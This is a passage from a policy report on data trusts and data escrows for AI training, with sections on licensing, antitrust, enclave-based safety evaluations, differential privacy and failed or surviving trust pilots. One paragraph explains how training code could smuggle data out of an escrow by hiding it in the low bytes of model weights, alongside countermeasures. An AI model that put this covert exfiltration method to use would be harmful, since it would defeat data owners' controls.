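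Publishers already sell such access. Quartz (2026) reports that the academic publisher Wiley made two AI deals worth $44 million in total, and that Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024. Under the first contracts, developers mostly paid flat fees for training, but publishers now also charge when an AI system looks up their pages to answer a question. Charging for lookups suits a trust well because the trust can cut off a developer that stops paying, whereas it could not remove the influence of an old article from a trained model.

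Small contributors are largely missing from these deals. The competition policy publication ProMarket notes that only the largest owners can negotiate directly with AI companies. Collecting societies, including the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and VG WORT in Germany, have begun to offer AI licences for their members' work. A trust could build on these societies or compete with them. Timing may matter because Brookings (2026) warns that the prices and commissions agreed now will be hard to change once they become normal.

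Synthetic data, which AI models generate, is another substitute. In 2023, Chan and colleagues expected it to improve and saw this as a reason to set up a trust soon, before human data lost its importance. But *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which people come to rely on a good AI model, which makes their work more alike, and training on that work makes later models worse. If this is right, developers will still need original human work, even if they need less routine text.

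The same model gives reason to doubt that strict copyright alone would help. Even if developers had to get permission from every creator, a large buyer's market power would push prices too low, and the most original creators would lose most. Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that accounts for how creators' works affect one another and subsidises innovative contributions. A data trust could play this role, but its trustees would have to distinguish original work from work that is merely unusual.

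If a national trust raised the price of data in Britain, a company might train its model in a country with looser rules and sell it to British customers. The government could close this gap by requiring a licence to sell a model in Britain instead of to train one there. The EU's AI Act does something similar on a small scale. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining and, according to the act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. A regulator could much more easily enforce such a rule against a company with European customers than against someone who posts model weights online for free.

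### Antitrust and the proposed safe harbour

Even willing contributors may break competition law by bargaining together, because it normally forbids independent sellers to agree on a price, which would make buyers pay more. If 50,000 photographers instruct a trust to demand $100 each and to boycott any developer that refuses, a court might treat the trust as a cartel. American songwriters' societies do sell joint licences, but courts have for decades supervised the largest, ASCAP and BMI, and limited what they can charge.

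RadicalxChange wants a safe harbour, a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let qualifying groups of rights holders form joint negotiating bodies and bargain in good faith with large AI developers. If the talks failed, the dispute would go to binding arbitration. The main precedent is the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let American farmers market their produce through cooperatives. The case for the exemption is that a few powerful buyers already distort the market, so letting the sellers organise restores some balance.

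RadicalxChange reports that the Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability. Congress has not yet passed such a law. The closest earlier bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have given news publishers roughly the same protection in negotiations with large online platforms. It repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee with bipartisan support but never reached a full Senate vote.

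Congress could pass the exemption without settling the fair-use dispute, which RadicalxChange presents as an advantage. But permission to refuse together gives little bargaining power if developers don't need consent. For public web pages, the exemption would matter mainly if courts narrowed fair use or if the law required developers to accept an arbitrator's price. It would immediately affect bargaining over material that developers can't get without a contract, such as private archives and live access to news.

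Congress could also create a new right. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* discusses a "learnright" over the use of works to train AI, as well as other scholars' proposals for levies and compulsory licences. A compulsory licence would guarantee payment at a price set by law, but rights holders could not refuse. That might suit illustrators who mostly want an income, but not a trust that wants to keep certain data out of AI models.

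### Refusing hazardous data

Control over training data might also make AI safer. Chan and colleagues propose that the public data trust should separate dangerous material from its main dataset. A diverse panel of experts would oversee these decisions and publish its reasons. The trust could require licensees to undergo audits, or to offer a model only through an online service that limits heavy use. It could also pay for data that helps developers train safer models, and keep some test questions out of the training data so that a model couldn't score well by memorising the answers.

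A trust's refusal to share data works best when it has the only copies. Suppose several laboratories have unpublished measurements of how particular mutations help a virus spread. If the laboratories placed this data in a trust whose founding document forbade its use in general-purpose AI, a developer could not simply find it elsewhere. The trust could still let a vaccine researcher use the data under strict conditions.

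The case for withholding published material is much weaker. A trust can leave a virology paper out of its own dataset, but the paper stays in the journal and in copies developers made years ago. A model might also infer much of the paper's content from textbooks that nobody would think to restrict. Dangerous material also has protective uses. Chan and colleagues point out that developers may need violent images to build a filter that blocks them, so the trust would have to decide whom to trust with the restricted data.

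Trustees may also not be free to put safety first. If the founding document requires them to maximise contributors' income, refusing a lucrative but risky licence could breach their duty, so its drafters would need to state the safety purpose explicitly. Even then, a trust funded by royalties earns more when developers sell more AI. Chan and colleagues suggest royalty funding to reduce the trust's dependence on the government, but this would make it more dependent on the companies it is supposed to restrain.

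## Data escrow as a technical system

If a trust gives a vaccine researcher a copy of a dangerous dataset, it can sue her for misusing the data, but it can't make the copy disappear. A data escrow avoids giving her a copy. She sends her program to the escrow, which runs it on the data and returns only the result that the trustees have agreed to release.

### How Data Station works

Xia, Zhu and colleagues built an escrow of this kind at the University of Chicago and describe it in *Data Station* (2023). Their co-author Raul Castro Fernandez also worked with Weyl on dividing payments for training data.

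Data owners upload encrypted data and write policies for its use. Each policy names a user, a program and a dataset. It might let one epidemiologist run one search program on one hospital's records and do nothing else. Owners can "seal" a dataset, so that no program can touch it without a policy and other participants don't know it exists. They can also let the system run programs on the data but hold back the results until they agree to release them. A request of this second kind goes as follows:

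1. A user asks to run one of the programs registered with the system.
2. The system works out which datasets the program may use, from the owners' policies and settings.
3. It runs the program in an isolated space that contains only those datasets, and notes which ones the program opens.
4. If the result draws on data that its owner has not yet agreed to release, the system holds the result and tells the owner who wants it and which program produced it.
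5. If the owner agrees, the user gets the result. If not, the system discards it.

The system logs every request, policy check and release. Owners can read the entries about their own data, but an outside auditor can read the log only if every participant signs a contract allowing it. A developer could therefore block an audit, so a trust using this design would be wise to require participants to consent to audits before they join.

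The log could also help with payment. An escrow that ran the training would have its own record of the datasets used, which a trust would otherwise have to get from the developer. RadicalxChange's *Data Escrows* suggests using such records to pay contributors fairly. It would also give the escrow's operator a fiduciary duty and some discretion, whereas Data Station only enforces the owners' choices.

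Data Station keeps the data encrypted on disk and runs programs in a secure enclave, which participants can check by remote attestation, so they don't have to trust the company that owns the machine. These measures protect against an operator who reads the disk or memory, but not against one who damages the files or turns the machine off.

### What the tests measured

Xia and colleagues tested Data Station with eight participants who wanted to train a shared model without showing each other their data. They compared it with an ordinary unprotected server and with two federated learning systems, Flower and OpenFL. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machine and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them.

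| Task | Data per participant | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict whether someone earns under $50,000 | About 4,500 records | All systems reached similar accuracy, and OpenFL took slightly longer |
| Recognise objects in small pictures | 6,250 pictures | Federated learning took about three times as long to reach similar accuracy |
| Detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays | 3,810 X-rays | Federated learning took about 11 hours against 4, and OpenFL ran out of memory |

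The test conditions favoured federated learning because each participant held a random sample of the data. Real hospitals see different kinds of patients, which usually makes federated learning less efficient. Many federated systems also expose the weight changes, which an attacker can sometimes use to reconstruct part of the data.

Xia and colleagues say the escrow adds minimal running time compared with the unprotected server. Checking permissions took 12 seconds with 5,000 datasets and 100 programs registered, which meant half a million policies. That is less than 0.1% of a four-hour training run, but it would be a nuisance for someone making a quick search.

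They also compared Data Station with Sieve, an earlier file-sharing system that relies on cryptography instead of an enclave. Downloads from Data Station were 10 to 100 times faster. Uploads were about 10 times faster when the owner had few programs to authorise, but only 25% faster with 100 programs.

The main drawback of Data Station's enclave was that it couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. It also ran on only one machine.

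### An escrow on the phone

Data Station requires people to upload their data. *Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2026) proposes leaving it on the user's phone or laptop. An app would give the device a query for the data it needs and code to run on that data. The device would run both and return only the result. For example, a weather app could get a forecast while sending its server only the user's approximate region.

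The escrow is "bolt-on" because it attaches to the software tools that developers already use to access contacts, photos and locations on Apple devices. Apple would act as the escrow and reject apps that tried to get around it. Zhu and Castro Fernandez have built a prototype, but only Apple could require developers to use the escrow.

The researchers examined ten open-source apps, including Wikipedia and the messaging service Signal, and found that the escrow could handle most of their uses of personal data. It couldn't handle live speech transcription, for example, because the phone doesn't store the speech as a file. The researchers acknowledge that open-source apps are a biased sample, since their developers already favour transparency.

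In tests on a MacBook with up to 100,000 contacts or photos, the escrow added very little time compared with using Apple's tools directly. The overhead stayed low because the escrow fetched only the records each query needed. An alternative design that first copied the photo library into a database took 130 seconds to copy 100,000 photos.

The bolt-on escrow fully supports only computations on one person's data. A map service that estimates traffic, for example, has to combine many people's locations, so its app must still copy each person's data to the company. An app must also copy the data if the company won't reveal its algorithm. In both cases, the escrow can show people that their data is being copied and let them refuse.

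Training an AI model usually involves both problems, since it combines data from many people and developers guard their methods. Phones could instead send approved data to a shared escrow like Data Station, under the control of a trust. In an interview with the University of Chicago, Castro Fernandez called data trusts and technical escrows complementary layers, because trusts still need a way to enforce their decisions. He and Zhu leave open the problem that people tire of permission requests and start approving everything. Trustees could help by setting rules for thousands of members at once.

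### Hiding the model as well as the data

An AI developer may be as unwilling to upload its model to someone else's machine as a hospital is to upload its patient records. This complicates safety testing, because the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret from the evaluator, and the evaluator may want to keep its test questions secret from the developer.

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic to try running such a test in an enclave. The assets were public stand-ins for secret ones. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

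1. Each side kept its asset on its own server and published a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions.
3. Both sides read and signed the code, and could check the enclave by remote attestation.
4. The model and questions travelled over an encrypted channel to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.
5. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

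The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest went to writing and approving the code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run.

The trial didn't test a large model, a cluster of chips or a way to hide the model's architecture (how its weights are arranged). It also didn't show that either organisation would trust the enclave with something it needed to protect.

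A later trial involved real secrets. Google DeepMind (2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested one of its Gemini Flash-Lite models on confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an organisation that audits AI. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their questions or the model's answers. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep Google out.

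### Training a model on escrowed data

The same approach could let a company train on a trust's data. Suppose four hospitals have each placed 50,000 chest X-rays in a data trust, and a company wants to use them to improve a model that detects pneumonia.

- **Deposited:** The hospitals upload their encrypted X-rays and diagnoses, and the company uploads its existing model and training code.
- **Approved:** The trust's engineers read the code and try it on invented X-rays. The trustees then write four policies, one for each hospital's dataset, allowing the company to run that exact program. If the company changes the program, it needs new approval.
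- **Released:** The company gets a report on the new model's accuracy. It may also get the weights, or it may have to leave them in the escrow, where clinics can send an X-ray and receive a diagnosis.

The last choice, whether the weights leave the escrow, matters most. If the company takes the weights, it can install the detector in any clinic, and the trust can't get the weights back. If the weights stay in the escrow, the trust can stop the service if the company breaks its contract, but someone must pay to keep the machines running. In Data Station's tests, participants received only the model's predictions.

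Whoever hosts the enclave has some power over the service. In *Double Blind Evals*, a paper on enclave testing, the host's only special privilege is turning the enclave off. That may be acceptable during a short test, but clinics that relied on the detector would need a backup.

### What a trained model can give away

A model's weights are calculated from its training data, so they can carry some of that data out of the escrow. A dishonest company could do this deliberately. Suppose the pneumonia model has 25 million weights of four bytes each. The training code could replace the least important byte of each weight with little effect on accuracy, hiding 25 megabytes of data, enough for 2,500 images of 10 kilobytes each. Reading the code should catch crude versions of this trick, and the escrow can also round the weights before releasing them.

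Training can leak data even when no one intends it to. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers, by using the model and checking its output. Models also tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. Someone who had a patient's X-ray might therefore be able to tell that it was in the training set, and infer which hospitals could have treated the patient.

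Keeping the weights in the escrow and limiting the model's answers to yes or no reduces the leak. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 answers can reveal no more than 1.25 kilobytes, while the weights file is 100 megabytes. But doctors lose useful detail, because they would get the same "yes" for an X-ray that the model rates 51% likely to show pneumonia as for one it rates 99% likely.

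Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what any output reveals about one record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. For a simple count, the escrow can add random noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including or removing one patient changes the chance of any answer by at most about 11%, and the count is off by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a disease with 5,000 patients, but it makes the answer nearly useless for one with 20. The protection also weakens with each question. A hundred such questions about the same patients bring the total $\varepsilon$ to 10, which guarantees very little because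 one patient's data could then change the chance of a given set of answers by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Training with differential privacy limits how far each example can change the weights, then adds noise to the changes. The privacy guarantee has a tiny chance of failing. In 2022 Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind used this method with $\varepsilon = 8$ to reach 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the image-recognition task in Data Station's tests. Ordinary training can exceed 95%. The gap was much smaller when they started from a model already trained on other images without differential privacy. On ImageNet, a harder test, such a model came within 4.3 percentage points of the best result from ordinary training at the time.

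Differential privacy reduces performance more in language models. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained entirely with differential privacy. Google found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers single passages of text, so it gives weaker protection to a writer whose work appears in thousands of passages.

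Differential privacy doesn't hide patterns that hold across many records. If hundreds of records in a virology dataset show that a certain mutation helps a virus spread, a model trained with differential privacy can learn this without revealing any single record. A trust that holds hazardous data would therefore have to control who uses the model and what they ask it.

### How far this is from frontier training

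Data Station ran on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors. Even at a generous $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations a second, such a machine would take more than six million years to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations.

GPU enclaves greatly reduce the gap. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for a protected H100. If that held across 10,000 chips, it would add only about 15 days to the 290-day run in the section on detection. But neither enclave evaluation trained a model, and chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of these exchanges could reveal secrets about the model, a problem they say researchers still need to address.

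Two smaller uses are closer to practice. One is running a finished model inside an enclave, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes as "becoming operationally feasible", citing a service that Microsoft already offers. The other is additional training on a trust's data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment. For a model with 3 billion weights and an archive of 100 million words (about 130 million tokens), that comes to

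$$6 \times (3 \times 10^9) \times (1.3 \times 10^8) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

One H100 could do this in about 100 minutes at the rate used earlier. A newspaper trust could therefore let developers train on its unpublished archive without waiting for a frontier-scale enclave.

All these designs depend on the enclave's hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves, some of which let an attacker infer secrets from timing or other side effects of a computation. Manufacturers can fix many flaws with updates, but an update can't recover data that has already leaked. Someone with physical access to the machine usually has more ways to attack it, so security also depends on who guards the building. For data that would stay dangerous for decades, trustees might reasonably require the machine to be on their own premises, with no outside connection and a person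 checking each result before it leaves.

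## What data trusts have done in practice

A data escrow can carry out trustees' decisions, but someone still has to appoint the trustees and pay for their work. Most attempts to do this since 2018 have ended with a report or a cancelled project. UK Biobank, which advocates cite most often as a success, predates the policy debate about data trusts and isn't legally a trust.

### Three British pilots

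From December 2018 to March 2019, the ODI ran three pilots with government money:

| Pilot | Partner | Data | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife | WILDLABS, a conservation technology network | Video and sound recordings of animals | Help developers build tools against the illegal wildlife trade |
| Food waste | WRAP, a non-profit | Companies' records of wasted food | Measure and reduce waste in supply chains |
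| Greenwich | The borough council and the Greater London Authority | Parking, electric car charging and home heating | Improve city services |

These were feasibility studies, and none set up a working trust. For the Greenwich pilot, the Open Data Institute interviewed officials, held workshops with potential data users and drafted an outline of what a trust might contain. Involve's *Could "data trusts" increase trust in data?* describes how some Londoners were asked about their hopes and fears for a trust that would collect data from heat sensors in homes. According to the Open Data Institute, the food waste team had three months to find out what stopped businesses from sharing their figures and to design a legal structure that could work internationally.

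The clearest case for trustees came from the wildlife pilot, where academics had collected recordings for research and developers wanted them for software. The ODI concluded that a trust could help in such conflicts because trustees would be legally responsible for their decisions. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that advised on two of the pilots, explains that data holders and users might have no say over access, or might take part in decisions without being able to dominate them. The firm also found that each trust would need its own structure and rules, which makes trusts expensive to copy. The ODI asked for template agreements and guidance on business models to reduce the cost.

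The Open Data Institute (ODI) reported "huge demand" from organisations around the world to explore data trusts, but the government-funded pilots lasted under four months, too short to test whether organisations would pay for a trust themselves. When the pilots ended, the ODI's chief executive, Jeni Tennison, asked funders to support a next phase for pilots such as the wildlife one, and WILDLABS said it was looking for money to set up a trust. None of the three pilots appears to have led to a permanent trust.

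### The Urban Data Trust in Toronto

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, made a much larger proposal and wanted to collect the data itself. In 2017 it won a competition to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront, where it would build sensors into the streets and buildings. Its client was Waterfront Toronto, a non-profit corporation that the federal, provincial and city governments had created in 2001. *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (Botero Arcila, 2025) cites the view of Blayne Haggart, a scholar who followed the process, that Sidewalk won mainly because it offered to commit US$50 million.

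Residents soon wanted to know who would control the data. Sidewalk proposed a "civic data trust" in October 2018. In June 2019 it published a 1,500-page master plan, which renamed the body the Urban Data Trust and extended the scheme to 190 acres. Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, sets out the design in detail. (She sat on Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel but wrote in a personal capacity.) It would have worked like this:

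1. Anyone who wanted to collect data in the district's shared spaces, or to use data that someone else had collected there, would file an assessment of the purpose and the privacy risks.
2. A board of five would approve the request, refuse it or attach conditions. One member would be an expert in data governance and law, and the others would represent academia, the public sector, business and the community.
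3. An approved applicant would sign a contract, pay a fee towards the trust's costs and enter its sensors in a public register.
4. By default, it would remove details that identified people and make the data available to everyone.
5. The trust could audit the applicant, remove its sensors or sue it for breach of contract.

Sidewalk had written these rules and would have been the first company subject to them. It also suggested its own projects as the trust's first test cases. The Centre for Free Expression's *"Urban Data" & "Civic Data Trusts" in the Smart City* (2019) calls it "highly problematic" for a company to design its own regulator. Waterfront Toronto shared the blame because its call for proposals had asked the winner to help create the legal frameworks for privacy and data sharing.

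The trust would also have had power over people who had never agreed to it. If Toronto's elected council had decided to put sensors on street lights across the city, it would have needed the board's permission to include those in the district. A community group using an app to count visitors to a park would have had to apply too. But the trust would have had no power over what Sidewalk called "transaction data", which people hand over through websites, phones or paper forms. According to Scassa, Sean McDonald, who writes about civic data trusts, objected that this division would make the most sensitive data the most proprietary.

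Making most of the data public was meant to prevent a monopoly. The Centre for Free Expression points out that this might not have worked, because a company with Google's computing power and existing data could do far more with a public dataset than a local start-up could. Lisa Austin and David Lie of the University of Toronto considered the policy incoherent because, if some data could harm whole groups of people, the trust had as much reason to review the release of that data as its collection.

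The legal basis was weak as well. A Canadian trust needs identifiable beneficiaries, and according to the Centre for Free Expression the general public can't be one. Sidewalk therefore said in its master plan that the Urban Data Trust was not legally a trust. It would have been a private non-profit that relied on contracts, and according to National Magazine's *Designing data trusts*, Austin and Lie thought this would put it outside both federal and provincial privacy law. Ontario's laws also prevented public bodies from simply handing the management of their data to an outside organisation, and the province changed this too late for Quayside.

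On 31 October 2019 Sidewalk agreed to abandon the trust. Waterfront Toronto also cut the project back to its original size and took charge of its digital governance, as Communitech's *The Ambitious Venture of Sidewalk Labs* describes. Sidewalk cancelled the project on 7 May 2020, citing economic uncertainty and the state of Toronto's property market during the pandemic.

Few observers accepted that explanation as complete. National Magazine says even the project's supporters blamed its failure mostly on the plans for personal data. Botero Arcila agrees that fear of surveillance drove the opposition, but argues that the project may have been bound to fail because Canada had neither suitable privacy law nor a public body fit to oversee it. Some caution is warranted about blaming the trust itself, because the project lasted six months longer than the trust did, and early 2020 was a bad time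 to begin any large property development.

The case is weak evidence of how a publicly controlled trust would have done. Zarkadakis (2020), in *How data trusts can democratize the AI economy and accelerate innovation*, suggests that a trust run independently and democratically by citizens' representatives might have saved the project. Sidewalk's version gave the community one of five board seats. Even with a better board, people walking down a street could not have chosen a different trust, or none. Botero Arcila knows of no data intermediary that has succeeded where data is collected as constantly as it would be in such a district, and finds the best examples in medicine, science and the platform economy.

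### UK Biobank

UK Biobank, the leading medical example, holds health data and biological samples from more than 500,000 volunteers. It recruited them between 2006 and 2010, when they were aged 40 to 69. It started with about £62 million, mostly from the government's Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. Chan and colleagues cite it as an example of a data trust when arguing for a national one.

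UK Biobank is a charitable company that owns its database and samples, and its directors must pursue its purpose of supporting health research. Volunteers can withdraw and ask it to stop using their data, but they don't elect the directors and aren't beneficiaries who could sue them for disloyalty. UK Biobank is therefore better evidence for independent management of data under a clear public purpose than for the fiduciary duty that defines a data trust.

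Researchers from universities or companies in any country can apply to use UK Biobank's data. They must propose health-related research in the public interest, pay a fee and sign an agreement. If they break the agreement, UK Biobank can deny further data to them and other researchers at their institution, and can inform their funders and regulators, according to Paprica and colleagues. Those penalties work best against scientists who will need more data later. Since 2024, most users have had to analyse the data on UK Biobank's online platform instead of downloading it, which brings the arrangement somewhat closer to the data escrow described in the previous section.

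UK Biobank's genome sequencing project is one of the few worked examples of a price for access to pooled personal data. The £200 million project, announced in 2019, aimed to read the whole genome of every participant. Four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) contributed £100 million, roughly £200 per participant, in return for nine months of exclusive access to the results. Other researchers could then apply for the data on the usual terms. The participants received no payment.

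Commercial use has also caused disputes. In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with insurance companies, although it had said in its early years that insurers would not get access. UK Biobank replied that it had released only data without names or other identifying details, for approved health research. Participants who had taken the earlier promise to rule out any sharing with insurers had no vote, and their main remedy was to withdraw.

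### Later pilots and Europe's register

In Britain, Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal for bottom-up trusts led to the Data Trusts Initiative. *The future of data trusts and the global race to dominate AI* (Artyushina, 2021) describes its launch at the University of Cambridge. The initiative chose three pilots in 2022, using philanthropic money. One, Born in Scotland, concerned data about pregnancy and early childhood, and another concerned the data of residents in the Devon town of Brixham.

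The third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, studied whether patients who had refused to share their medical records might agree if trustees controlled access. In 2021 more than a million patients in England opted out of sharing their family doctors' records for research and planning, after the government announced a new national system for collecting them. Such patients are arguably the best test of what trustees add, because people who would share their data anyway don't need a trust to persuade them. The initiative produced research and practical advice, but none of the three pilots seems to have become a lasting trust with control over a large body of data.

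The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created a legal category for data intermediaries, which are businesses or non-profits that connect people who hold data with people who want it. An intermediary must notify a national authority, provide this service through a separate legal entity and not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests, which resembles a trustee's duty. The act also lets non-profits register as "data altruism" organisations, to which people can donate data for the public good.

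By late 2025, only a few dozen intermediaries and a handful of data altruism organisations had registered in the EU, which has about 450 million people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules and moving them into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and a company could run an intermediary as a separate unit instead of setting up a new company. This would make it cheaper to become an intermediary, but it would also weaken the protection against conflicts of interest, because a company that sells AI services could more easily run an intermediary as well.

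### Twelve requirements from Canada

While the Toronto dispute was going on, people who already ran data-sharing schemes in Canada met to agree on what such a scheme needs. Paprica and colleagues brought together 19 people from fifteen organisations and initiatives for six hours on 3 December 2019. Participants listed everything that might be essential, then crossed off whatever a well-functioning data trust could do without. Twelve requirements remained:

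- **Law:** authority to collect, hold and share the data.
- **Governance:** a stated purpose, openness about activities, an accountable governing body, and rules that can adapt.
- **Management:** clear policies for handling data, safeguards under regular review, and a continuing process for managing risks.
- **Users:** training before access, and an agreement with monitoring and penalties.
- **Public involvement:** early and continuing engagement, with separate efforts to reach groups who have a special interest.

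The list omits independence and funding, though the paper says that even light-touch schemes need funded staff. The participants came mostly from publicly funded health organisations, which may explain both omissions. A hospital network with a government budget worries less about next year's funding than a new trust does. The organisers didn't invite commercial data-sharing schemes, and they hadn't yet discussed the list with the public.

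The table compares the five cases on three of the Canadian criteria, as well as on funding and independence.

| Case | Legal authority | Funding | Independence | Participation | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODI pilots | Studied only | Government, until March 2019 | Planned | Interviews and workshops | Never tested |
| Toronto | Contracts, with no new law | Applicants' fees, never collected | Separate body, but Sidewalk wrote its rules | Consultation, and one board seat in five | Audits and lawsuits, but no special powers |
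| UK Biobank | Volunteers' consent | Public bodies, charities, companies and fees | Its own board | 500,000 volunteers, without votes | Charity and data regulators |
| Data Trusts Initiative pilots | Studied only | Philanthropic grant | Planned | Discussions with the public | Never tested |
| EU intermediaries | EU regulation | Varies, often customers' fees | No use of the data for their own purposes | Varies | National authorities can fine them |

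Of the five, only UK Biobank combines firm legal authority, long-term funding and a large number of willing contributors. But its participants have little power, so people's willingness to join seems to matter more for survival than their role in governing. The Toronto project suggests that a scheme has to offer people more control if they can't refuse to join. Alison Paprica told National Magazine that the project's main fault was involving the people concerned too little at the outset. Sidewalk and Waterfront Toronto did consult them, and about 11,000 people had visited Sidewalk's exhibition by mid-2019, but by then the company had already settled the broad plan.

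### Licences to AI developers

No data trust in the stricter sense, with independent trustees and a duty of loyalty, is publicly known to have licensed data to an AI developer since 2024. The closest cases come from societies that already collected royalties for their members. In September 2025 STIM, which represents more than 100,000 Swedish songwriters and music publishers, introduced a licence for training AI on their songs. Songfox, a start-up whose customers make AI-generated cover versions, was the first company to take the licence.

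Under the licence, developers pay fees and a share of their revenue. They must also use software from another company, Sureel, that is meant to trace which songs influenced each output. This tests in practice Sag's objection that nobody can do such tracing reliably. If he is right, STIM could still collect the money but will have to divide it in some rougher way.

One start-up is weak evidence of demand from the largest developers. But STIM could begin without solving most of the problems that stopped the other schemes, because its members had already given it rights to manage and it had staff, bank details and decades of practice in dividing payments. A new trust would have to build all of that before its first sale.

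### Why so few have lasted

Organisers most often mention the need for money. WILDLABS and the ODI both asked for more funding in 2019, and the one large success had tens of millions of pounds before it recruited its first volunteer. This is decent evidence that trusts need patient funding, but it doesn't show that more funding would have saved the others. People who run pilots nearly always ask for a second grant, and a funder may refuse because it doubts that anyone will use the result. The Toronto project had a rich backer, but that backer was the company the trust was supposed to control.

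Lack of demand fits more of the record. The ODI found plenty of interest and the EU offered a ready-made legal status, but few organisations went on to build anything. AI developers in particular can often get similar material elsewhere. UK Biobank avoids this problem because nobody else can supply half a million people's genomes together with their medical histories. The evidence is indirect, though, because there is no published case of a large developer refusing a valuable collection offered through a proper data trust.

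Legal uncertainty clearly hurt the Toronto plan, and the ODI's lawyers advised against using British trust law. But it is a weaker explanation in general, since UK Biobank manages with an ordinary charitable company and few organisations have adopted the EU's new legal category. The European evidence is ambiguous because the act added costs as well as certainty. A sharp rise in registrations under the Commission's simpler rules would suggest that the old obligations had been keeping intermediaries away. Without one, lack of demand would look more likely.

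The evidence on participation is the easiest to put in numbers. UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people, and about 5.5% of them joined. That was enough for medical research, where half a million people can reveal a great deal about everyone else. It would be a poor result for a trust that wanted to bargain. If a trust controlled 5.5% of a developer's data, the pricing formula used earlier gives

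$$C = \left(2 - 0.945^{-0.3}\right)^{-1/0.3} \approx 1.06$$

so the developer could replace the data with about 6% more compute. On a $1 billion training run, the trust could charge at most about $60 million, compared with $270 million if it controlled 20%. A bargaining trust might recruit better than UK Biobank, which asked people to give up a morning for blood tests and paid them nothing. It might also recruit worse, because it would lack the appeal of curing diseases.

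The number of trusts that have failed also depends on what counts as a trust. Artyushina wrote in 2021 that most data trusts then operating existed because of Solid, software that lets people keep their data on a server they control. Under that broad definition, many trusts already existed, but their survival is weak evidence of whether trusts with independent trustees could work.

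## Who controls the custodian

A data trust gives its trustees power over other people's data for as long as it lasts. The custodian of a compute escrow would be even more powerful, because a body that can switch off 30% of a country's AI chips can pressure that country's government over matters unrelated to AI.

If either the depositor or its rivals appointed all of the custodian's members, the other side would have good reason not to trust it with the depositor's chips. Each side should instead appoint some members, who then choose the rest, as in the Algiers tribunal. A member whose government can recall them at any moment will find it hard to vote against that government, so the founding agreement should fix terms of office and list the grounds for early removal.

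Funding is another means of control. An annual fee of 0.1% on the $150 billion deposit in the earlier example would bring in $150 million, but a depositor that could stop paying could easily weaken the custodian. Paying several years in advance, as with the uranium bank, removes that option for a while.

The agreement should also specify what happens if the custodian collapses, because the two forms of compute escrow would harm different parties. If the holders of licence keys stop operating, the depositor loses the use of its chips even though it has kept its promise. If the custodian of a foreign data centre stops operating, the chips keep running but the rival loses its guarantee. Naming a successor in advance would reduce both risks.

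The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations, and Garrido-Merchán applies her findings to AI. In the communities that lasted, monitors usually answered to the people who lived under the rules, most of whom could help change them. Penalties increased with the seriousness of the offence, and disputes got a quick, cheap hearing. These are sensible tests for a custodian, but rival governments can't easily shame a cheat the way villagers who share a canal and meet every day can.

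### Which country's law applies

More than one country can claim authority over the same data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains the competing legal principles. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens on its soil. The nationality principle lets it give orders to its own companies abroad. States also invoke a protective principle, which covers foreign conduct that threatens their security. Microsoft may therefore have to obey both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States when it operates a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

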